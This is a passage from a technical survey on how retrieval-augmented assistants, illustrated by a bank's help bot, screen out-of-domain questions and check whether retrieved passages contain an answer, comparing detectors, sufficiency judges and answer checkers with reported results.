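2. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the documents differ most from one another. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to that one, and so on. The researchers keep the top 200 of these directions, which are called principal components.
3. They narrow the 200 down further, either by keeping the components with the most variance or by using sample questions. In the version with sample questions, a t-test measures how clearly each component separates in-domain samples from out-of-domain ones, and they keep the components with the lowest p-values.
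4. The system projects a new question onto the chosen components by multiplying its embedding by each component, position by position, and adding up the products. This gives one coordinate per component.
5. A rule or a trained classifier compares those coordinates with the coordinates of the sample questions and labels the new question in-domain or out-of-domain.

#### A worked example in two dimensions

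Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the two chosen components are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All the numbers here are invented. The question about the withdrawal fee has the embedding (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), so its first coordinate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.80 and its second is 0.40. The question about the boiling point of nitrogen has the embedding (−0.5, 0.25, 0.2), so its coordinates are (−0.10, 0.20). The bank has five sample questions to compare these two questions with.

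| Sample question | Label | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| How do I replace a lost card? | In-domain | (0.60, 0.20) |
| How can I earn 2.5% on my savings? | In-domain | (0.70, 0.50) |
| How many withdrawals are free? | In-domain | (0.85, 0.55) |
| How long do I boil an egg? | Out-of-domain | (−0.30, 0.40) |
| Who won the 1998 World Cup? | Out-of-domain | (−0.50, −0.10) |

The t-test divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the uncertainty in that difference. The result is about 9 for the first coordinate, where the averages are 0.72 and −0.40, and about 1 for the second, where they are 0.42 and 0.15, so a designer who could keep only one component would keep the first.

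Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried three simple rules. Each draws a shape around the new question and takes a majority vote of the sample questions inside it. The shape is a ball, a cube, or a box with a different length along each component. If the shape contains no sample questions, the system declines to answer.

| Shape | Samples near the withdrawal fee question | Samples near the nitrogen question |
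|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 0.2 | Savings, free withdrawals: accept | None: decline |
| Square with sides of 0.5 | Lost card, savings, free withdrawals: accept | Egg: decline |
| Rectangle, 0.5 by 0.25 | Savings: accept | None: decline |

All three rules correctly decline the nitrogen question and wrongly accept the one about the fee. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether a page gives the amount. The help pages determine the directions, but the vote depends entirely on the sample questions. If a bank's sample questions include none about the old notice for a charity run, the bank could therefore decline a question about when the run starts, even though a page gives the answer.

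The researchers also trained three standard classifiers on the coordinates. Logistic regression and a support vector machine each learn a boundary between the two groups. A Gaussian mixture model fits bell-shaped clusters to the questions and assigns a new question to the cluster that most probably produced it. The shape rules typically used 15 components or fewer, while the boundary classifiers averaged well over 100.

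#### Four older measures

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared their detectors with four existing ones, which all use the full 768 numbers.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a question is from the average in-domain question, in units of how much in-domain questions usually vary. When the coordinates vary independently, the formula is

distance = √[ (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + … ]

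Here x is a coordinate of the new question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate across in-domain questions. A question that lies 0.3 from the mean is three standard deviations away if σ is 0.1, but only one if σ is 0.3.

The k-nearest-neighbours method uses a question's distance to the closest in-domain samples (three in these tests). In the worked example, the average distance to the three nearest samples is 0.19 for the fee question and 0.86 for the nitrogen question. The method also works for a corpus on several separate subjects, where the average question might not resemble any real one.

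ViM measures the part of a question's vector that a projection discards. In the example, projecting onto the two components discards everything along the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). The discarded part has length 0.40 for the fee question and 0.55 for the nitrogen question. A large discarded part suggests that the question doesn't fit the pattern of in-domain questions. ViM combines this length with the output of a classifier.

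ODIN starts from a classifier's confidence scores. It softens the scores and nudges the input in the direction that raises them, which tends to widen the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It works badly if the classifier is already confident about out-of-domain questions.

### Accuracy on ordinary and hostile questions

For the ordinary tests, the researchers used 16 subjects, including chess, cooking, law and finance. For each subject, they took out-of-domain questions from the other subjects and used equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain questions. They also built harder tests for two health corpora, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on drug and alcohol use. GPT-4o wrote hostile questions for both, and the vaccine test also included real messages from the 4chan attack described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The first three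 methods used components chosen by the t-test.

| Method | Ordinary questions | Generated attacks, vaccines | Generated attacks, drugs | 4chan messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 90.1 | 93.7 | 87.0 | 76.1 |
| Support vector machine | 95.4 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 60.7 |
| Gaussian mixture | 93.7 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 51.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.0 | 94.4 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.2 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
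| ViM | 85.1 | 93.7 | 70.8 | 76.6 |
| ODIN | 95.7 | 84.9 | 90.6 | 35.3 |

Almost any method works on ordinary questions, where the task is to tell a chess question from a cooking question. On these, the ball averaged 90.1% with components chosen by t-test and 90.9% with components chosen by variance, which is little difference. No method is consistently best on the hostile questions. Mahalanobis distance scores highest in the table on generated attacks on the vaccine corpus and lowest on those on the drugs corpus.

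#### Scores that declining everything could earn

The 4chan scores are less impressive when compared with what a system would get by declining every message. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that a minority of their 201 hand-labelled messages were answerable. They don't give the split, but it can be estimated from two of their shape rules, the cube and the rectangle with components chosen by variance. Both scored 76.6%, or 154 out of 201. On the wider collection of 4chan messages, these rules found a neighbouring sample for fewer than 1% of questions and so declined nearly all of them. Declining every hand-labelled message would therefore probably score about 76% too.

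If they did the same on the labelled sample, about 77% of it was out-of-domain, so declining every message would score about 77%. The best method scored 77.1%, which is one more message correct. On this evidence, no method did meaningfully better on the 4chan messages than declining them all.

Several methods also share a score of 93.7% on the generated attacks against the vaccine corpus, but for a different reason. This test set mixes vaccine questions with attacks, and the ball contained neighbouring samples for about 44% of the set. If the two kinds are equally common, declining everything would score only about 50%.

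The result is still open to doubt because the best radius was 0.01, compared with 0.22 for ordinary questions, so a question passed only if it landed almost exactly on a sample. That suggests many in-domain test questions closely repeated training questions. In a later test, GPT-4o rephrased 150 vaccine questions to share as few words as possible with the originals, and the ball accepted only 73.

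#### The need for sample out-of-domain questions

The method needs examples of questions to decline, and its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of examples. When the out-of-domain samples came from unrelated subjects, the ball correctly classified 98.5% of a test drawn from the same sources, but detected only 53.3% of the generated attacks and 64.3% of the 4chan messages. The support vector machine correctly classified 97.6% of the same test, but detected only 61.9% of the attacks and 74.4% of the messages.

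Many of the generated attacks are about the corpus's subject, such as the claim that vaccines cause more deaths than COVID, while others are unrelated, such as the question of whether some religions are false. Some labels are also doubtful, since a corpus of expert replies to worries about vaccines might well contain an answer to a question about microchips in vaccines.

A bank would have the same difficulty. It can easily collect unrelated questions, such as ones about eggs and chess, but those won't help the screen reject a partially related question, such as why all bankers are thieves. For that, the bank would also need samples of partially related questions, and these would fall among the in-domain samples, as the fee question did in the worked example.

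#### Comparison with GPT-4o

The researchers say their screen is competitive with asking a language model to judge each question. They tested this on the 150 rephrased vaccine questions and 150 messages from 4chan. The language model was GPT-4o, and its prompt included the corpus's questions and the generated attacks as examples.

| Detector | In-domain questions accepted, of 150 | 4chan messages declined, of 150 | Right decisions, of 300 |
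|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 134 | 48 | 182 |
| Ball | 73 | 98 | 171 |
| Rectangle | 50 | 119 | 169 |
| Support vector machine | 107 | 57 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 126 | 89 | 215 |

The Gaussian mixture did best of the screens, but "competitive" overstates its performance. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 50% for accepting every question. It caught about a third of the 4chan messages, while GPT-4o caught 59%. The rectangle caught more than GPT-4o, but only by declining two thirds of the questions it should have accepted. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their screen can't match a prompted model at catching out-of-domain questions. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

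The 4chan messages in this test came from the wider collection, which includes some that the corpus can answer. If the share was the same as in the labelled sample, about 35 of the 150 were answerable, and accepting them was correct. Counting them this way would improve both detectors' results, but it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o declined 41 more messages than the Gaussian mixture did.

To see what happens when hostile questions get past the screening, the researchers had GPT-4o answer all 300 questions using retrieved material and prompts that told it never to refuse. Human raters found the answers to 4chan messages slightly less relevant than the other answers (4.37 against 4.71 out of 5) and about equally correct. However, they judged correctness by medical standards, not by whether the corpus supported the answers.

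The screens' main advantage is speed. Once the question's embedding is available, the shape rules take about 18 millionths of a second and the classifiers about 26. GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. A system with a retriever has to embed the question anyway, although it may need a second embedding if the screen uses a different embedding model.

The full-length methods are also fast. Nearest neighbours took 27 millionths of a second and Mahalanobis distance, the slowest, took less than a thousandth, so reducing the number of dimensions saves no time that a customer would notice. The reduction may still help a developer understand the screen, because some components correspond to a recognisable theme, such as who is eligible for a vaccine.

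### Testing how well a question fits

A bank that is just starting out may have no good examples of questions to decline. Li and colleagues, who proposed the probability-based definition of relevance, describe a screen that needs only questions known to have answers in the corpus. It uses a goodness-of-fit test, which checks statistically whether an observation could plausibly come from a given distribution.

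The procedure begins by recording the best similarity score for each known question. For a new question, the system then works out

p = 1 − (1 + number of known questions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of known questions)

A small p means nearly all the known questions are closer to the corpus than the new one. Suppose the bank has 199 known questions. If the best score for a new question is 0.55 and 193 of the known questions score at least that high, p is 1 − 194/200, or 0.03. This is below a significance level of 0.05, so the assistant declines. If the withdrawal fee question scores 0.95 and 80 known questions score at least that high, p is 1 − 81/200, or about 0.60, and the assistant accepts it.

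This is still a cut-off on similarity, but unlike 0.6 or 0.85, it corresponds to an expected rate of declined in-domain questions. At a level of 0.05, the screen should decline about 5% of them, as long as customers' questions resemble the known ones. The bank can also recalculate the cut-off whenever it changes the embedding model, since a score of 0.6 may mean something quite different under another model.

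A language model can write the known questions from passages of the corpus. In one test with general-knowledge questions and a corpus of medical abstracts, the screen caught 99.6% of out-of-domain questions whether it used real or generated in-domain questions to set the cut-off. But generated questions remove the guarantee on false refusals, because customers may phrase questions differently from a language model.

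#### Near and far questions

Li and colleagues tried seven ways of summarising the scores, including the best score, the 32nd-best, the average of the top 32, and an "energy" score that sums exponentials of the similarities, which gives more weight to high ones. They used two medical corpora, one of textbooks and one of PubMed research abstracts. Each out-of-domain set contained either other medical questions, which are close to the corpus, or general-knowledge and common-sense questions, which are far from it. The table gives the AUROC for the best score.

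| Out-of-domain questions | Textbooks | PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.968 | 0.657 |
| MMLU (medical exams) | 0.854 | 0.744 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.946 | 0.829 |
| WikiQA (general knowledge) | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The screen separates general questions almost perfectly on both corpora, but its results for medical questions vary much more. On the PubMed corpus, all seven summaries scored between 0.58 and 0.66 for the BioASQ questions, which is not far above chance. The energy score was slightly better than the best score on most sets with the textbooks but worse on every set with PubMed, so a builder would have to test both.

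The labels come from the data set that each question belongs to. Nobody checked whether the corpus answered the questions labelled out-of-domain, and PubMed abstracts may well answer some questions about biomedical research, which would make the screen look worse than it is. But data sets also differ in style, so some of the high scores may reflect how exam questions are written rather than their subject.

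Li and colleagues also compared six embedding models. Retrieval with MedCPT, which was trained on medical searches, gave the most accurate answers to US medical licensing questions, but MedCPT had the lowest AUROC for detecting questions outside the textbooks. Medical training seemed to make it worse at distinguishing general questions from medical ones. A bank that switches to an embedding model specialised in finance should therefore retest its screen, even if the search results improve.

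#### Drift in customers' questions

A second version of the test looks at many questions together to find out whether customers have started asking about things that the corpus doesn't cover. The bank collects a batch of recent questions and compares their scores with those of known in-domain questions. For every possible score, it calculates what share of each group falls at or below it, and then takes the largest difference between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It reports a shift if

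largest difference > √[ ln(2/α) × (n + m) / (2nm) ]

Here n and m are the sizes of the two groups, and α is the chance of a false alarm. With 50 questions in each group and α at 0.05, the limit is 0.27. If 20% of the known questions have a best similarity of 0.7 or less but 50% of this month's questions do, the difference is 0.30 and the test indicates a shift. With 500 questions in each group, a difference of 0.09 is enough to indicate a shift.

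Li and colleagues replaced some of the in-domain questions in groups of 50 with out-of-domain ones and repeated each test 500 times. The test always detected a shift once 30% of the group were common-sense questions. For medical exam questions, the share had to be at least 60%.

The test would help a bank that launches a travel card and forgets to write a page for it, but only if many customers ask about the card and their questions score noticeably lower than usual. If the questions score as well as those about existing cards, the test will find nothing. A person would also have to read the questions behind any alarm, since customers may only have begun asking in-domain questions in a new way.

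### Why distance misses partially related questions

Researchers noticed the same pattern in banking assistants before RAG became common. Those assistants sorted each request into a fixed list of intents, such as changing a PIN or reporting fraud, and rejected it if the classifier's confidence was too low. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) removed five of 15 banking intents, including transfers and account freezes, so that requests for those were still in-domain but no longer supported.

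With five training examples per intent, the strongest classifier rejected 97.0% of unrelated requests but only 78.4% of requests for the removed intents. It correctly classified 83.8% of supported requests in both tests. The confidence scores for removed intents overlapped with those for supported ones, and shared keywords explained only part of the overlap. When Zhang and colleagues masked words such as "pay" and "bill" in a question about when a water bill was due, the classifier still assigned 84% confidence to the intent of asking for the bill's balance.

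More elaborate statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Search Engines Never Say No* made questions unanswerable by deleting the articles that contained the answers, and trained a detector on 14 statistics of the list of search scores. With its threshold set to refuse at most 5% of the answerable questions in a calibration set, the detector caught only 16% of unanswerable questions in one data set and 37% in the other. Using scores from a reranker raised these rates to 26% and 39%, and allowing 10% false refusals raised them further, to 46% and 61%. Other articles on the same subjects as the deleted ones remain in the corpus, and those still score well.

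*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) uses the term "semantic-answerability gap" for the same problem in searches for tables. Similarity reflects a text's subject, so distance can detect fully out-of-domain questions, often almost perfectly. But it detects a partially related question only when the question's subject is some distance from anything in the corpus.

For the bank, this favours a loose cut-off that lets nearly every in-domain question through and stops only those clearly about something else. Tightening it to catch the question about the withdrawal fee would mostly block questions that the pages do answer, as happened with the Harry Potter novels. The goodness-of-fit version is the easiest to start with, because the bank can write in-domain questions from its own pages and doesn't have to guess what else customers might ask.

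## Checking whether the retrieved passages contain an answer

A loose screen lets the question about the withdrawal fee through, and the retriever returns the passage on withdrawals. Before the generator writes anything, another model can read the question and the passages together and judge whether they contain an answer. This usually takes longer than comparing embeddings, but the judgement can depend on whether the passages state the amount.

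### The definition of sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that the passages lack.

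Relevance is a weaker condition, which the passage on withdrawals meets without giving the fee.

Entailment is stricter than sufficiency because it requires the passages to establish a particular answer that someone has supplied. Suppose a bank cuts its savings rate from 2.5% to 2%, but a page still gives the old rate. The page is sufficient because it gives a definite rate, but it does not entail the true answer. A sufficiency check therefore works on a live question, where nobody knows the answer in advance, but it does not detect out-of-date pages.

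Joren and colleagues give examples of harder cases. Passages that state only that Bob's mother was born in New York are insufficient to answer where Bob was born. They become sufficient if they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

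Vague questions are harder to classify. If a question asks which sport Mia plays, and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the paper counts the context as sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia. But the paper counts the context as insufficient for a question about the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, because the film has many cast members. At the bank, "What is the limit?" could be classified either way, so the builder should decide how the judge should treat such questions and put the rule in its prompt.

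### Prompting a model to judge sufficiency

The simplest prompt contains the question, the passages and a request for a one-word verdict. *The RAT* (2026) prints one that requires "Yes" if the documents are sufficient and "No" if they are not, with no explanation. Joren and colleagues based their prompt on their definition and got the best results after adding one worked example.

They tested several judges on 115 questions with passages, which they had labelled by hand as sufficient or not, without using the reference answers. They made the set difficult on purpose, so the passages often mention the person or thing in the question without answering it. The published precision and recall imply that 62 cases were sufficient and 53 were not, and the counts in the last two columns are based on that split.

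| Judge | Needs the right answer | Accuracy | Insufficient cases accepted, of 53 | Sufficient cases rejected, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, a smaller rater | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the answer's text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

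The entailment model rejected 17 sufficient contexts even though it was given the correct answer. It accepts a passage only if the passage supports that answer, so it rejects passages about a different person of the same name, even if they answer the question as worded.

FLAMe can process only short texts, so the researchers split the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe rated any piece sufficient. This can miss an answer that needs facts from two pieces, and each extra piece adds another chance that FLAMe wrongly rates one sufficient.

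With only 115 cases, Gemini's true accuracy on such questions could be from about 87% to 96%. The share of insufficient contexts that the judge accepts matters most to the bank, and it is even less certain. The judge accepted 4 of 53, or 7.5%, but the true rate could be from 3% to 18%.

Some ready-made judges also need the right answer. Databricks' *Context Sufficiency judge & scorer* compares the passages with expected facts or an expected response that the developer provides. A bank could use it on a test set to find retrieval failures, but not on customers' questions.

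### Faster judges and graded scales

A large model that reads every customer's passages adds cost and delay. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* describes a faster judge called RINSE, which runs on one graphics processor and typically takes 37 thousandths of a second. It adds up three scores:

- **Coverage.** The program cuts the question into short overlapping stretches and looks for a good match for each one in the passages.
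- **Answer text.** A small reading model looks for any stretch of text that it prefers to the option "no answer".
- **Joint reading.** A model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question with the five best passages. The program measures how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for sufficient contexts in the training data.

The passage on withdrawals would probably score high for coverage because it mentions both withdrawals and fees. It should score lower for answer text because it contains no amount.

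The researchers tested judges on pairs of cases, one with sufficient passages and one without, and counted how often each judge scored the sufficient case higher. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six data sets, where chance is 0.5. GPT-6 Luna, a model from September 2026, averaged 0.784 with the prompt from *Sufficient Context*. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.540 with the same prompt.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna. It could answer only yes or no, so it gave the same answer for both halves of 26 to 57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and ordered all the others correctly would score 0.80. GPT-6 Luna did better than RINSE on SQuAD 2.0 (0.799 against 0.684), where people wrote the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. Those questions are the most similar to the one about the withdrawal fee.

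RINSE had a modest effect as a filter. The researchers placed it in front of the 12 generators mentioned earlier, which were already instructed to decline. The share of insufficient cases that the system answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases it answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%.

How serious each kind of error is depends on what the system does after judging the passages insufficient. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge inside a search loop to decide after each search whether the evidence supports an answer. On questions that need several facts, the judge had a false-positive rate of 6.44%, but it misclassified 31.60% of sufficient contexts as insufficient. In a loop, this second error leads to another search, but in an assistant that searches only once, it would cause a false refusal on almost a third of the multi-fact questions for which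 the evidence was sufficient.

#### Scores between yes and no

A graded score lets the builder choose how strict to be. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring evidence from 0.0 to 1.0. Decisive evidence gets 1.0 whether it supports or refutes a claim, and irrelevant evidence gets 0.0. Scores in between cover partly relevant, inconclusive and conflicting evidence. When papers conflict, the judge must weigh their quality and not just count them.

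A single score would not be enough for the bank's assistant, because 0.5 could mean that a page answers half the question or that two pages give different fees. In the first case, the assistant should answer the half that the page covers. In the second, it should decline and alert the staff. The judge therefore needs to return a reason along with the score.

*TechRAG* (2026), a system for technical papers, uses a scale of 100 points. Up to 40 points depend on how relevant a reranker finds the top passages, and four other measures share the remaining 60. If relevance scores below 25, the system scales the other points down by

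factor = relevance score / 25, but at least 0.2

With a relevance score of 10, the factor is 0.4. If the other measures total 50, they contribute 20, and the final score is 30. A final score below 50 counts as weak and leads to a reworded search.

This scale would work poorly for help pages without changes. The passage on withdrawals could earn nearly all the points for relevance without stating a fee. Another 15 points are for evidence from several papers, but a customer often needs only one help page. *TechRAG* adds a review by a language model after the scoring, and the bank would have to rely mostly on that review to check whether the passages contain an answer.

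### Correct answers from insufficient passages

The main objection to declining whenever the context is insufficient is that it loses correct answers. In tests by Joren and colleagues, leading models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions whose passages the rater had labelled insufficient. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures imply that it answered about 78% of all questions correctly. Declining those with insufficient context would have reduced that to 69%.

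For this reason, the researchers combine the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence instead of declining every such case. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly treats it as a fault when models given only irrelevant passages refuse questions they could have answered.

A closed-corpus assistant has a different standard, so the objection applies only to answers that the passages support. The table lists the eight explanations Joren and colleagues give for the correct answers, with invented examples from the bank.

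| Why the answer was correct | Example at the bank | Should it count as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on a yes-or-no question | "Are branches open on the holiday?", with no page on holidays | No |
| Luck among a few options | "Which card costs more abroad, Blue or Gold?", with only Blue's fee given | No |
| The model inferred a link between facts | The page covers "customers under 18" and the customer asks about a 12-year-old | Yes, if the link follows from the meaning of the words |
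| Memory supplied a missing fact | The page sets a rate one point above the central bank's, which the model remembers | No |
| The question needed many steps | The total cost of a year of withdrawals, from the monthly rules | Yes, if the passages give every fact |
| The model guessed what a vague question meant | "What is the limit?", answered with the withdrawal limit | Only if the reply names the limit it gives |
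| The model knew the answer anyway | The boiling point of nitrogen | No |
| The rater or the grader made an error | The judge overlooked a fee in a table | Yes, if the passages do contain the answer |

The inferred link is the hardest of these to judge. In the paper's example, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe the game and state that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The answer is in the passages, so this inference fits the rule from Li, Guo and colleagues that a model may use memory to interpret a passage but not to supply a missing answer. Such inferences are riskier with a bank's own categories. A model might assume that the rules for "youth accounts" cover a student account when the bank treats them separately.

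The paper doesn't report how many answers each explanation accounts for. The researchers believe that knowledge from training explains most of them, although some correct answers remained when they excluded questions that the model could answer without passages. If they are right, most of the nine percentage points that Gemini would lose on FreshQA come from answers that a bank's assistant should not give. The assistant would also lose some answers that it should give, because of the rater's errors and long chains of reasoning. A bank can estimate this second loss by reading a sample of the in-domain questions that its judge rejects.

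### Checking the drafted answer

Sufficient passages don't guarantee a good answer. Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to combine the facts they were given or to do the arithmetic. Checking the finished draft can catch such errors. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), which audits questions about Mexican financial regulation, separates checking the draft from checking the passages, because a set of passages may be unable to support any correct answer, whatever the generator writes.

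Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, describe a checker that works as follows:

1. It treats the draft as one or more claims. The main tests used short answers with a single claim.
2. For each claim and each passage, a small language model estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
3. A program summarises these estimates. The summary includes the share of claims with support, the strongest support and refutation, the disagreement between passages and the retriever's uncertainty.
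4. A classifier uses the summary to label the draft "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".
5. The system gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and the score below reaches a threshold.

score = P(supported) − β × u

Here u measures uncertainty and conflict in the evidence, and β sets how much u lowers the score. With P(supported) at 0.80, u at 0.5 and β at 0.2, the score is 0.70.

The summary is needed because simpler ways of combining passages fail. Suppose the draft gives $500 as the overdraft limit on the account that pays 2.5%. One passage gives a $500 limit for the Everyday account, but no passage gives that account's rate. A checker that keeps only the highest support score, say 0.9, would accept the draft. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can hide one strong result. If one of five passages refutes the draft with a probability of 0.95 and the others are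 neutral, the average probability of refutation is only 0.19.

Qiu and colleagues tested the checker on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA questions by removing evidence, replacing it or altering the answer. They report the average F1 over the three labels.

| Checker | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| One model reading all the passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
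| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| Averaging over passages | 0.652 |

The retrieval scores in this test depended partly on how the researchers built it. Without those scores, SURE-RAG did worse than the model that simply read all the passages together, so the elaborate summary may not be worth the trouble. Its main advantage is that a developer can see which passage led to a refusal.

The order reversed on HaluBench, a set of more natural errors, where GPT-4o's F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.739 and SURE-RAG's was 0.334. Good results on artificially damaged examples may not carry over, so a bank should test a checker on drafts its own assistant wrote.

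A checker can also fail if it relies on the generator's own confidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested four methods that use a generated answer. The questions were about invented news events that no model could have been trained on. The methods scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence, almost the same as chance, because the generator was just as confident in answers that its evidence did not support. All four used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

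The checker needs the customer's question as well as the draft, because the pages can fully support a draft that gives today's mortgage rate when the customer asked about next March's. The answer-checking prompt in *The RAT* requires the judge to consider whether the answer addresses every part of the question. Overstatement is harder to catch. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that models sometimes made the covered parts sound stronger than the source did, even when told about gaps in the material, and that language models and people disagreed most about these cases.

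#### Exact quotations

If the assistant must quote its evidence, a program can check the quotation exactly. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply this check as the model writes, for use in aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals exactly. After the model writes an opening square bracket, the system allows only words that continue an exact quotation from a passage, until the model closes the bracket. With earlier methods that let the model write its own quotations, fewer than 40% of quotations in technical domains were exact.

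The guarantee covers only the wording inside the brackets. The assistant could quote "six withdrawals a month before fees apply" exactly and then add "$5" outside them. The bank could catch this with a simpler rule that any amount, rate or date in the reply must also appear in the quoted text. The rule would also block some correct calculations, but calculated answers are the ones that most need a second check.

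### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's activations may contain information about whether its answer is reliable, even when its reply sounds confident. The SABER method in *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these activations to estimate separately whether the model would answer correctly from memory and whether it would answer correctly from the passages.

SABER first records the model's activations when it reads the question alone. The model then writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the passages. It rereads each one to evaluate it, and SABER averages the activations from these readings separately for memory and for the passages. Two small classifiers turn the results into one probability for the memory answer and one for the passage answer. If neither reaches 0.5, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the more reliable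 answer.

The researchers trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, many paired with passages that contradict what the model learned. The table compares SABER with the best method that only prompted the model to decline when unsure. "Wrong" is the share of given answers that were wrong, and F1 is for declining when neither source gave a correct answer.

| Model | SABER: answered | Wrong | F1 | Best prompt: answered | Wrong | F1 |
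|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 16.2% | 72.5 | 59.8% | 28.8% | 56.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.5% | 12.9% | 78.0 | 81.6% | 38.5% | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.6% | 17.2% | 76.8 | 70.7% | 41.9% | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.0% | 17.0% | 76.6 | 73.0% | 44.8% | 42.0 |

Part of the difference comes from SABER declining more often on three of the models. When its threshold was set so that it answered as many questions as the prompt did, its error rate was still 19 to 53% lower. Unlike the prompts, SABER also benefited from training on questions from the same data sets. All four models are small, and prompting may work better on larger ones.

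SABER does not fit a closed-corpus assistant as it stands, because it accepts answers from memory. A bank could ignore the memory answer and decline whenever the passage answer scores below the threshold, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that version. The bank would also need to retrain the classifiers on labels that record whether the passage supports the answer. The current labels record only whether the answer was true, so a correct guess from an insufficient passage counts as reliable.

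The method also needs the generator's activations, which companies that sell models online don't usually provide, and the six lines of reasoning take time. RINSE's joint reading avoids both problems by using the activations of a separate small model, with labels for sufficiency. On its own, the joint reading averaged 0.744 in the tests of paired cases.

### Searching again or stopping

When a check finds the passages insufficient, the assistant can decline or search again with different words. Another search helps if the corpus has a page that answers the question and the retriever missed it. If there is no such page, searching again takes time and gives the generator more text that almost answers the question.

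Each additional search also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 6.44% of insufficient contexts, the rate in *S2G-RAG*, and its errors are independent across searches, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 12% after two searches, 28% after five and 49% after ten. Repeated searches often return the same passages, so the real increase is probably smaller.

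*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured how search affected nine models' responses to 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), rested on false premises (how many eggs tigers lay) or were too vague (the capital of Georgia, which is both a country and a US state). Each model answered with and without a search tool, which it could use up to ten times per question.

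With search, models answered 68.8% of answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%, but they declined about 48% of unanswerable ones, down from 54%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them declined slightly more often with search.

When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, correct answers stopped increasing at about seven searches, while correct refusals kept falling. GPT-4o-mini also declined an unanswerable question less often after a series of answerable ones, which is the usual situation in customer service.

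These results support a low limit for the bank, such as one reworded search after the first. Its corpus is small, so a second failure with different words is fair evidence that no page has the answer. The bank can check the limit on its test set by counting how many in-domain questions each extra search finds an answer for, and how many partially related questions it leads the system to answer without support.

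#### Passages that signal a missing answer

Xie and colleagues also examined what the searches returned for unanswerable questions. A language model sorted the documents into positive ones, which seemed to support an answer, and negative ones, which indicated that the question had no answer. Only 13 to 22% of the documents were negative, since people mostly write about what they know.

| Documents retrieved | Unanswerable questions declined, range over six models |
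|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The pattern is strong, but it does not prove that the negative documents caused the refusals. When retrieval returns only negative documents, the question may also be one that any model would classify as unanswerable, such as who will win a future election.

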